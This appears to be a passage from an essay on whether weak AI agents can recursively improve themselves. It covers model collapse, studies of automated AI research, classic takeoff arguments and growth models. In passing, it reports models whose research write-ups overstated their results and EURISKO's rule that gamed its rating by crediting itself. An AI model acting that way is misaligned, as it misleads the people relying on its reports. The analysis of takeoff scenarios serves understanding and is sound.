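A model can also revise the same work repeatedly without retraining. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed introspection as a threshold for self-improvement, note that a well-known method of this kind, Self-Refine, stops producing improvements after a few rounds. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. New information per round fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make them add more new information again.

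A system that judges its own work can seem to improve when it has stalled. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) mentions a model that judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

Repeated training on a model's own output can also make the model worse, a process known as model collapse. Rare words are the easiest way to see how it works:

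1. A model learns from a collection of human text in which some rare word appears once.
2. The model writes a new collection of the same size. Even if it uses the word at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear at all.
3. The next model learns only from the new collection. If the word is missing, that model never learns it, and neither does any later one.
4. If the word happened to appear twice, the next model treats it as twice as common as it really is.

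By this arithmetic, 53% of such words are gone after two generations and 84% after ten. The arithmetic is the same as for Turing's pile when each idea produces exactly one new idea on average. Rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear in the same way. Real models also make mistakes, which the next generation learns as if they were true.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) observed such a collapse in a small language model. They gave each generation of the model the start of a passage about medieval church architecture. By the ninth generation, the model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

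Collapse is avoidable. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues added each model generation's text to the original human text instead of replacing it, and the models didn't collapse. STaR also protects against collapse by starting each round from the original model and keeping only reasoning that reaches a known correct answer. But an agent without access to outside data would be in real danger of collapse, and a weak agent would be in more danger because it makes more mistakes.

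Training can fail even when the test of a model's work is sound. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that in one programming study, a model's success rate rose during training and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, although the test correctly checked whether its programs worked throughout.

### Doing AI research

A better scaffold can improve a model's performance, but it can't turn a small model into a superintelligence. An agent would have to do AI research to improve much further.

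AI systems already do well at research on improving AI when the research has a clear score. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a system called A-Evolve-Training that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. It chose data, changed the recipe, launched training runs and decided what to keep. It placed eighth among about 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the top human entry. When its internal score kept reaching record highs but its outside results didn't improve, it stopped relying on the internal score. Luna also had a misleading signal and kept relying on it, but had no outside result to compare it with.

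Finding a new idea is harder. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

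Epoch AI's task also had a clear score, since anyone could measure how much a new method helped. Researchers can use such a score to check whether an idea has worked, but not to decide which idea to try next. AlphaZero could play millions of bad games of chess while learning to play well, but each attempt at training a model costs money, so a system that has to train one to test each idea can't afford to try many bad ideas.

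In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues also removed the clear score, by giving agents two research questions from researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, but the agents failed at deciding what would count as a good answer, a part of research that has no automatic test.

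A newer result, from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), points the other way. *TasteVal* tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

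Choosing experiments is a large part of what people mean by research taste, so AI can now do more than carry out other people's plans. But in TasteVal, someone had already chosen the problem and a way to score the outcome. The results are consistent if the models are now very good at searching efficiently towards a goal they can measure, less good at having a new idea that the search depends on, and poor at judging work when there is no measure. The three studies also used different models, which could explain some of the disagreement when a skill doubles every three months.

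### Weak starts and outside tests

Stronger models have usually gained more from self-improvement. This holds for STaR, STOP, Absolute Zero and the models that rewrote their own scaffolds, and these methods differ enough that coincidence is unlikely. The main exceptions are models that already scored near the top of a test and had little room to improve. There is less evidence that a stronger start makes gains last longer. It comes mainly from STOP and Absolute Zero, and the results in *Mind the Gap* count against this claim for models that judge themselves.

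No system that started out weak has improved much without an outside test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, ranks the tests these systems use. Proof checkers rank first because they never accept a false proof, followed by running a program, a trained judge, and the model's own confidence. Across the papers, systems with better tests improved more. The survey calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Software sorted the papers, mostly by keywords, so the survey is a reasonable summary of the field rather than an experiment.

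The survey also covers more direct evidence from a benchmark of written instructions for agents. Instructions written by people raised the agents' success rate by 16.2 points, while those written by models made no measurable difference. A later system narrowed the gap by testing and revising the models' instructions. R-Zero is perhaps the best example of a modest model improving without any outside test, but the answers it learned from were getting worse by the third round.

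Many of the published gains may also be less reliable than they look. Chen and colleagues read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks that hadn't been used to select it, and only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results. Twenty-six studies claimed that the system became better at making improvements, which is the most important claim here, but only four of them compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget.

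These experiments probably understate what AI systems can do, because most of them lasted only days or weeks and were run by universities and small companies using fixed models. The large laboratories can retrain the model itself, and they don't publish everything they find. Most of the experiments also concern programming and mathematics, where good tests are easy to run, so similar loops would probably do worse in other fields.

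We can learn little from these experiments about very weak agents. Even GPT-2, which couldn't start improving itself, had learned English from millions of web pages, and every agent that rewrote its own scaffold could already program. Nobody has yet shown an agent that started out unable to program, learned to by improving itself, and then used that ability to improve further.

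## How does a weak start differ from the usual argument for an AI takeoff?

The best-known arguments for an AI takeoff start with a machine, built mostly by human engineers, that already designs machines at least as well as people do. They therefore don't need an agent that teaches itself to program. Much of the reasoning in each argument fails if self-improvement starts with a weak agent instead.

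### Good's argument

Good made his 1965 argument in three sentences. In steps, it goes like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. (This premise fixes the starting level.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
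5. The better machine can design a better one still, and so on, which produces an intelligence explosion.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) supplied the fourth step, which Good didn't state. If humans design a machine that can design something better than any machine humans can design, then that machine can design something better than itself.

A weak agent is worse at designing machines than its makers are, so the third step of Good's argument is false for it, and an intelligence explosion doesn't follow. The agent might still be able to improve itself, since its makers may have missed or rejected some improvements, but Good's argument gives no reason to expect either success or failure.

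Good did consider a machine of ordinary human ability. In August 1962 the scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building one, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought that if people could build it, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. People would therefore get from one to the other by spending more money, without the ordinary machine's help. He also expected them to teach the first ultraintelligent machine much as they would teach a child.

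In 1959 Good expected the period just before the explosion to be very short, with hardly any time between having no very good machine and having many exceedingly good ones. He wanted more research on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers, partly because it would lengthen this period and give people a chance to adapt.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers divides the rise to superintelligence into stages:

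1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, or superintelligence. (This premise fixes the level at which self-improvement starts.)
4. So there will be AI++.

Each stage depends on there being no obstacle such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, though he thinks years would also be a reasonable estimate.

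He expects people to get from AI to AI+ by extending the method that produced the AI, so the machine doesn't have to contribute anything until it is already more intelligent than every human. If people produced the AI by machine learning, for example, they could improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. Not every method can be extended. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but people can't produce geniuses by getting better at reproducing.

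Chalmers then relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a designer with 100 points of ability can build a machine with 110. According to the thesis, a designer with 110 points can build a machine with at least 121. If every machine builds the best successor it can, the 25th machine has more than 1,000 points.

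Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to this process, because gains that keep shrinking may add up to only a limited total.

Even if the thesis holds at every level of ability, it doesn't guarantee that a weak agent can build anything better than itself. In Chalmers's formal version, design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence, so it also falls at least in proportion when intelligence falls. If a designer with 100 points of intelligence can build a machine with 110, a designer with 50 can build one with at most 55. It might manage only 20, or be unable to build a machine at all.

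Chalmers's main evidence makes a takeoff from a weak start look less likely. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and suggests that a fairly small gap in design ability explains why Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. If small gaps matter that much, an agent slightly less able than Turing may be able to design almost nothing of importance.

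Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that one example from the early days of computing can't show that proportional gains will continue through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. The second point matters more for a weak start because it suggests that general intelligence may be a poor predictor of whether an agent can improve itself.

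Chalmers says that, in principle, the process need not start at the human level. A system far below that level could reach superintelligence if it could make a significantly better system, which could make a better one, and so on. But he thinks humans are the clearest example of a system with this ability, and that it isn't obvious that less intelligent systems have it. He mentions the Gödel machine and evolution as possible exceptions, but nobody had managed to put the first into practice, and he considers the second a less direct kind of creation.

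### Yudkowsky's baby

Yudkowsky's seed AI comes closer to a weak start than Good's machine does, but he didn't expect it to develop alone. The e-book chapter *Intelligence Explosion* quotes a 2008 passage in which he calls a newly built AI a baby. If it had to improve itself, he wrote, it would "almost immediately flatline". He thought its programmers would have to improve it using their own intelligence and knowledge until it could make improvements large enough to lead to others.

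Yudkowsky's example of a flatline was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. EURISKO made discoveries by following rules of thumb, and it could apply those rules to one another. It improved some of its rules, and the improved rules made a few further improvements, but then progress stopped. Yudkowsky gave two reasons. The program was far less capable than the people who wrote it, so its first gains didn't make it capable enough to find more. It also had only a few opportunities for improvement at any level of ability, and it soon used them up.

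One of EURISKO's rules also got a high rating by listing itself as the source of other rules' discoveries. Lenat had to watch for and correct such mistakes, so even the early gains were partly his work.

Yudkowsky expected that a process that truly directed its own improvement would either stall or run away. If a system's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, gains die out when the feedback is slightly too weak and accelerate when it is slightly too strong. He thought progress would stay steady only if diminishing returns balanced the feedback almost exactly.

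The balance doesn't have to be that exact. In the earlier example, the agent's monthly gain rose with the square root of its ability, and it kept improving without runaway growth. The same is true whenever gains rise with ability, but less than proportionally. A weak agent could therefore improve for a long time without taking off, as long as it could tell good changes from bad ones.

When critics suggested that something might slow an AI's progress, Yudkowsky asked why the AI wouldn't just remove the obstacle. His reply is reasonable if the AI is very capable and the obstacle is something like a badly written program or an inefficient company. But a weak AI might not know what was slowing it down, and no AI can change the fact that the remaining improvements are harder once the easiest ones have been made.

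### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom analyses the speed of a takeoff with a simple formula:

Rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A system improves quickly if a lot of skilled effort goes into it or if it is easy to improve.

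Recalcitrance can rise or fall. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, which is easy at first because the corners and edges are easy to find, gets harder in the middle, and becomes easy again when few pieces are left.

The optimisation power can come from people, from the system, or from both. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where the system's own actions begin to contribute more than people's work. Much of the early progress can come from outside the system.

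Suppose we measure a system's ability by the number of average engineers it could replace, and its ability starts at 1. Every ten engineer-months of work raises its ability by 1, however capable it already is. In one version of the example, 100 engineers work alongside the system, and in the other it works alone.

| Months | Ability with 100 engineers | System's share of the work | Ability when working alone |
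|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 4 | 48 | 32% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 117 | 54% | 2.1 |
| 12 | 217 | 68% | 3.1 |
| 24 | 895 | 90% | 9.8 |

With the engineers' help, the system reaches the crossover in the eighth month. By then it has gained about 116 points, and the engineers' work accounts for 80 of them. If the engineers left then, the system would still gain about 12 points the next month, instead of 22. The system that works alone doesn't pass 100 points until the 49th month.

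Passing the crossover does not mean that a system's gains will compound, or even that the system is good at improving itself. The crossover depends on how much help a system gets as well as on how capable it is. The system that works alone does all its own improving, so it is past the crossover from the start, but it progresses far more slowly than the other one.

The example also favors the weak system by assuming that its work is always useful and that improvements never get harder. If the system broke as many things as it fixed, it would make no progress alone, but 100 engineers could still improve it.

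In Bostrom's account, the takeoff starts when a machine matches a typical adult with access to modern information and technology. People are still doing most of the improving at that point, and the machine takes over most of it later, at the crossover.

Bostrom suggests that a machine at that level might have some large, easy gains available, such as reading a whole library very quickly or running on far more hardware. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reading group's discussion of his chapter, one participant asks why the AI wouldn't have read most of the internet already, while it was becoming intelligent enough to read at all. Roughly that has since happened with language models, whose developers trained them on a large part of the internet, using as much hardware as they could afford, long before the models could do AI research.

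These easy gains are therefore more likely to help an AI that starts weak than one that starts at human level. But an AI's builders, rather than the AI itself, usually collect the text and buy the hardware.

In most takeoff arguments, people do much of the early work, whereas a weak agent would have to improve itself. Good expects people to build a machine that is already better than they are, and Chalmers expects them to extend the methods that produce human-level AI. Yudkowsky expects programmers to help the AI improve, and Bostrom describes a system that gets most of its early improvement from others. These arguments could all be right about a takeoff even if no weak agent ever improved itself much, so evidence that weak agents stall does little to refute them. They also give little reason to expect a weak agent to succeed.

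### Hanson's economy of tools

Most of the objections to the usual arguments also apply to a weak agent, though some affect it more than others. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought it unlikely, because tools have always helped people make better tools, and the improvements usually spread across the economy.

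Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools improve one another so quickly that it will soon outgrow everyone else. Most investors would be sceptical. The closest real example he found was Douglas Engelbart, whose research group invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart planned to use the group's tools to build better tools. Many of the group's inventions became common, but it never outgrew the rest of the computer industry.

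Any company makes only a small part of what it uses, so improving its own product speeds up its work only a little. If a firm's programming tool makes coding 10% quicker and its engineers spend a fifth of their time coding, the tool saves them only 2% of their time. The firm still depends on other companies for its chips, electricity, offices and most of its software. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* makes a similar point about the crossover, when a system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than outsiders do. The participant says that interest in a project often grows, but that this is a long way from the project rivalling the rest of the world in producing what it needs.

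Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough. The computer mouse made Engelbart a little more productive but didn't redesign his brain, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing. This is a good reason to expect a stronger loop for AI than for tools like the mouse. But it's still unclear whether one AI would get far ahead of the others, because they could also rewrite themselves, and discoveries can leak.

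Hanson's objection is much stronger against a weak start. The usual argument starts with a machine that designs AI better than anyone else, while a weak agent begins behind the rest of the economy. In the crossover example, when the lone system passes 100 points in the 49th month, the system with 100 engineers has about 10,700, making it about 100 times as capable. The weak agent could buy or copy other people's improvements, but it would then be improving along with the economy rather than through its own work.

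### Chollet's surroundings

In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of what makes a person intelligent. People also depend on their bodies, language, tools and everything earlier generations learned. A much better brain in the same surroundings might therefore achieve only slightly more. He pointed out that most people with extremely high IQs don't accomplish anything extraordinary. He concluded that making one part of this system more intelligent wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, because other parts would hold it back.

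A defender of the usual argument can reply that an AI doesn't need to build a civilisation, since it can use the one that exists. It can read more in weeks than a person could in a lifetime, and it may be able to improve the parts of its surroundings that are software. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't develop human abilities, which suggests that the brain matters too.

If surroundings account for much of intelligence, as Chollet argues, a weak agent with excellent tools could do far better than its own ability suggests. But somebody would have to provide those surroundings, and an agent that can't improve them will soon reach the limit of what they offer. This part of his objection therefore counts heavily against a weak agent working alone, but much less against one in a well-equipped laboratory.

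Chollet also argued that self-improvement has diminishing returns. Science improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it has needed rapid growth in people and funding to keep progress roughly steady. He expected self-improving AI to follow the same pattern. This part of the objection applies less to a weak agent, which may still have some of the easiest improvements left to make, than to a strong one that has already made them.

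### Thorstad's missing evidence

Thorstad argues that rapid and sustained growth in intelligence would be so unusual that claims of it need unusually good evidence, which their defenders haven't given. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold, and many arguments for an intelligence explosion require faster growth.

Thorstad's general reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish near the surface are caught first, which leaves even a better fisherman with fish that are deeper and more cautious.

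Thorstad applies this to Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a system doubles its intelligence in seven and a half months and becomes infinitely intelligent after 18 months. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, based on the idea that a constant amount of research might double a system's ability every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. But the research effort behind computer chips wasn't constant. Thorstad cites an estimate that research productivity in the chip industry fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept up the pace only by spending far more.

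This is a strong criticism of the illustration. His argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power is less convincing, because it relies partly on chess and Go ratings. A steady rise in these ratings already represents exponential growth in playing strength, as Ord explained for chess.

Defenders of a takeoff can also reply that a lack of evidence for rapid growth isn't evidence against it. Past research relied on humans, whose numbers grow slowly and who don't become much more intelligent from one decade to the next. If AI researchers multiplied and improved quickly enough, they might more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad's drug figures show how quickly discoveries get harder to make, but not how quickly a growing number of better researchers could make them.

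A takeoff from a weak start is harder to support with evidence. People who predict a takeoff from human level have to defend rapid growth only above that level, while those who start with a weak agent have to defend growth below it as well. They can't cite the agent's designers as evidence that it could improve itself, because the designers are more capable than the agent.

Whether a lack of new ideas would hold back a weak agent depends on why it is weak. An old or cheap AI may be far behind the best systems, and people may have already published most of the improvements it needs. It could catch up by copying them, much as a poor country can adopt technology that rich countries spent decades developing. Improvements would become hard to find only as it approached the best existing systems. But if an AI is weak because nobody knows how to build a better one, it would have no known improvements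 to copy.

### Naam's record so far

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) offers a more recent objection, based on measurements of AI progress. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that AI developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the present pace, and he sees no sign of runaway acceleration.

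If a loop has a strength of 1 when each gain leads to another of the same size, the estimate that it needs to be five to ten times stronger to reach that level puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2. An initial gain of 10% would then lead to a further 1% to 2%, then to even less, for a total of about 11% to 12.5%. This feedback is useful to a company, but people and computers would still supply most of the progress.

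Past measurements may not predict how strong the loop would be if AI did all the research. People still choose goals and judge the results, so a big improvement in an AI's programming ability may speed up only part of the work, but it might speed up everything if AI took over the other parts. The models' efficiency at choosing experiments has also been doubling every few months, so an estimate of what they contribute could soon be out of date. Naam himself says that better data are needed, that breakthroughs could change the outlook, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

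His estimate counts against a takeoff from a human-level start, and probably counts more strongly against one from a weak start. The progress he discusses comes from leading laboratories with expert staff and enormous computing power. If the loop is too weak to sustain itself there, a weak AI without those advantages is unlikely to have a stronger one. A weak AI might do better for a while by copying known improvements, but those gains would come from other people's research.

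### Weak at most things, strong at AI research

Self-improvement depends mainly on an agent's ability to design AI, not on its overall intelligence. I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument relies only on the machine's ability to design other machines. An AI that designed AI better than any engineer could start an intelligence explosion even if it couldn't write a decent novel, run a shop or understand a joke.

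Chalmers restates his own argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. The argument needs only a "self-amplifying" capacity, where increasing the capacity proportionately increases a system's ability to create systems with more of it. In his example, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still, programming ability could explode, whatever the system's other abilities.

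A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* suggests that a narrow program that improves algorithms might come before a general AI. It could work on its own code as an abstract task. It wouldn't have to understand people or deal with the physical world, so it would be much easier to build than an AI that can do everything a person can.

A narrow AI that was better than its makers at building its successor wouldn't be a weak agent in the sense that matters here, even if it was far below human level on most tests. An AI that matched an average person at everything would be weak, because the average person can't do AI research. It would meet Chalmers's definition of AI, but people would still have to do most of the work of turning it into AI+.

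Hanson's objection is somewhat weaker against the narrow designer, which starts ahead of its competitors at the task that matters most. Chollet's objection keeps its full strength, because the designer would still depend on computers, data and perhaps people to test its work. Thorstad's and Naam's concerns about diminishing returns apply as much to the designer as to a machine with broader abilities.

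The narrow designer would also need some way to become generally intelligent, since getting better at programming might not make it better at diplomacy or medicine. Chalmers replies that it doesn't need those abilities itself if it can build a system that has them, just as Deep Blue's engineers built a system that played chess better than they could. But a designer that knows nothing about diplomacy would need outside tests or people to tell whether the system it built was good at diplomacy.

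AI research requires several abilities, and recent models have done much better at choosing experiments than at inventing a training method. Such a weakness holds an AI back less if people can make up for it, or if the AI can do so by making many inexpensive attempts.

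## How fast could the loop run, and how much does the starting level matter?

How much a weak start costs an agent depends on how strongly each gain helps it make the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from the equation that economists usually use for this, in which A is capability and t is time:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

The left-hand side is how fast capability is rising, and k sets the general pace. The exponent r is an elasticity, meaning that a 1% increase in capability raises that speed by about r%.

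If r is between 0 and 1, a more capable agent improves faster in absolute terms but more slowly in percentage terms. The earlier agent whose monthly gain rose with the square root of its ability had an r of ½. If r is 1, growth is exponential, as it was for the system that worked alone and gained 10% a month. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability passes every finite level before a fixed date.

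We can work out how long the agent takes to get there. At capability A, a small extra gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA<sup>r</sup>). When r is above 1, adding up these times from the starting level A<sub>0</sub> to infinity gives

A<sub>0</sub><sup>1−r</sup> / (k(r − 1))

When r is 1 or less, the times add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote.

Suppose r is 2 and k is 1. An agent that starts at 1 needs half a time unit for its first doubling, a quarter for its second and an eighth for its third, so it reaches the asymptote after one time unit. An agent that starts at 0.1 takes ten. If r is 1.1 instead, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the starting level matters much less. The first agent reaches the asymptote after 10 time units and the second after 12.6.

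An agent doesn't need to reach infinity to be superintelligent, so it may be more useful to compare how long the two agents take to reach 1,000:

| r | Time from 1 to 1,000 | Time from 0.1 to 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 1.33 |
| 1.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10 |

The starting level matters most when the feedback is strongest. With an r of 2, the weak agent grows by only 10% per time unit at first, while the strong one grows by 100%. With an r of 0.5, the weak agent grows faster in percentage terms and soon reaches the strong one's starting level. If a strong agent took a year to reach the asymptote, one that started a thousand times weaker would take a thousand years with an r of 2, but two years with an r of 1.1.

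For most of that wait, an observer could reasonably conclude that the agent was making no significant progress. With an r of 2, the agent that starts at 0.1 takes five of the ten time units before the asymptote to double its capability, and nine to reach 1.

In this model, a weak start delays the explosion but never prevents it, because A<sup>r</sup> is above zero for any agent with any capability. That assumption is built into the equation and may be false. Both the value of r and the meaning of "ten times weaker" depend on how we measure capability.

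Ord describes a measure that avoids the hardest questions about intelligence. For an AI that can already do research, let A be how efficiently it uses computing power. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Economists use λ for how much extra researchers help, allowing for the work they duplicate, and β for how much harder the remaining ideas are to find. In this model, r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.5, a β of 0.4 makes r 1.1 and produces an asymptote, while a β of 0.6 makes r 0.9 and does not. Nobody can measure λ and β precisely enough to be confident whether r is above or below 1. The model also applies only to an AI that can do research, because running twice as many copies of one that can't would achieve nothing.

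### Losses and outside help

An agent can lose ability as well as gain it. Suppose it loses capability in proportion to how much it has:

dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup> − A

The gain and the loss are equal at 1, with the loss larger below that level and the gain larger above it. An agent that starts at 1.1 reaches the asymptote after about 2.4 time units. By then, an agent that started at 0.9 has fallen to 0.45, and it keeps declining towards zero. With this small addition to the equation, starting below 1 prevents an agent from ever reaching the asymptote instead of only delaying it.

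An agent could suffer such losses by accepting bad changes to itself, like the agent that tried 1,000 changes with an unreliable test. It could lose rare knowledge by training on its own output, or old skills by learning new ones. Its software could also stop working when programs it depends on change. The equation only illustrates how a threshold could arise. Nobody has measured these losses in a real self-improving agent, and the threshold is at 1 only because the gain and the loss have the same coefficient.

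The same kind of loss has the opposite effect if r is below 1. When dA/dt = √A − A, the gain is larger than the loss if A is below 1 and smaller if A is above 1, so every agent ends up at 1, however weak or strong it is at the start. The loss therefore sets a ceiling. Ord considers losses that are negligible at first and catch up with the gains later, which also produce a ceiling. He includes the possibility of an early ceiling caused by limitations in the AI that started the process.

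Outside help can remove the threshold. If people add a steady 0.3 to the rate of improvement, the equation becomes dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup> − A + 0.3, which is positive at every level. Even an agent that starts at zero then passes 1 after about 10 time units, beyond which it no longer needs the help, and reaches the asymptote about two units later. If people add only 0.2, an agent that starts at zero gets stuck at about 0.28. In this example, a modest difference in help matters more than a large difference in starting ability.

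### The time each turn takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant. A real agent has to find a change, build or train the next version, and test it before that version can contribute. Ord shows that this generation time makes an asymptote much harder to reach. If every turn of the loop takes a year, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however quickly the gains grow.

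Suppose r is again 2, but the agent improves once a year, each time adding the square of its present capability. If it starts at 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite, whereas in the continuous version it became infinite after one year. An agent that starts at 0.1 takes 11 years to reach 0.99, and then goes through almost the same sequence. It therefore takes about 16 years to get into the millions, compared with five for the agent that starts at 1.

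An asymptote is possible only if the generation time shrinks quickly enough that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. But if the turns take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote.

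The gains also have to add up without limit, but adding just 1 to capability on every turn would be enough for an asymptote if the turns shortened quickly enough. So according to Ord, an asymptote depends almost entirely on shortening the turns rather than on making bigger gains.

He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten the loop's turns indefinitely. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI better, so they soon run out of improvements. He therefore thinks faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote is much more likely. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential once the turns can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

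The process could still be fast and dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

Generation time also determines how long a weak start delays an agent. An agent that gains 10% per turn needs about 24 turns to become ten times as capable. That is 12 years if each turn takes six months, but less than six months if each takes a week. A weak agent may have shorter turns, but only while it stays small, because engineers can retrain a small model much faster than a large one.

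### A threshold in the research loop

The physicist's idea of a critical mass has a counterpart for research. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

R = χa / σ

The quantity a is how much a small gain in an AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Only a part χ of this potential reaches the next AI, because some ideas fail their tests and others have to wait for computers or approval. The remaining quantity, σ, is how much harder research becomes with each gain.

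Suppose a gain of one unit could make later research 30% more productive, but only half of that benefit gets through, so the actual increase is 15%. If the same gain makes further progress 10% harder, R is 15/10, or 1.5, and small gains grow from one cycle to the next. If only a quarter of the benefit gets through, R is 0.75 and small gains shrink, even though the AI is equally capable.

The threshold is therefore a property of the whole research loop, not a level of capability. A weak agent may be above it, because σ should be low while easy improvements remain. But an agent that can't tell good changes from bad ones will have a very low χ. In Burtsev's basic model, adding computers or researchers speeds up progress but doesn't change R unless it also changes one of R's three ingredients.

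Cycle time also matters. If R is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, a small extra gain takes at least about ten months to double, however much money a company spends. Faster growth requires a higher R or a shorter cycle.

Burtsev also simulated several cases. He put human-level AI halfway between present AI and a fixed limit, and superintelligence 80% of the way there. He chose the pace of research so that human-level AI would take 24 years without any feedback, then varied only a:

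| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to human level | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has good estimates of a, χ or σ, so these are illustrations rather than forecasts. When the AI starts below human level and a is 0.5, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. When a is 3, R rises slightly above 1 for a while, then falls below it again well before the AI reaches human level. A loop can therefore become self-amplifying while the AI is still fairly weak and stop being so before the AI is strong.

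Several research groups can also pass the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose each gain of 10 units at either of two laboratories leads to 7 more there and 4 more at the other. Each laboratory has an R of 0.7 on its own, but together they produce 11 new units for every 10, so their combined R is 1.1. A group of weak agents might benefit in the same way if they had different abilities and could use one another's discoveries.

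### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related condition in September 2026 and tried to test it with data. Better algorithms affect later research through two routes. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps it find improvements. The researchers multiply the elasticities along each route and add the results. If the total is above 1, progress can accelerate without extra outside inputs.

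For example, suppose the direct route has an elasticity of 0.3. On the second route, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 1.2%. The second route therefore contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the total is 0.9, just short of the required 1. In older industries, from farming to computer chips, the direct route alone has an elasticity well below 1.

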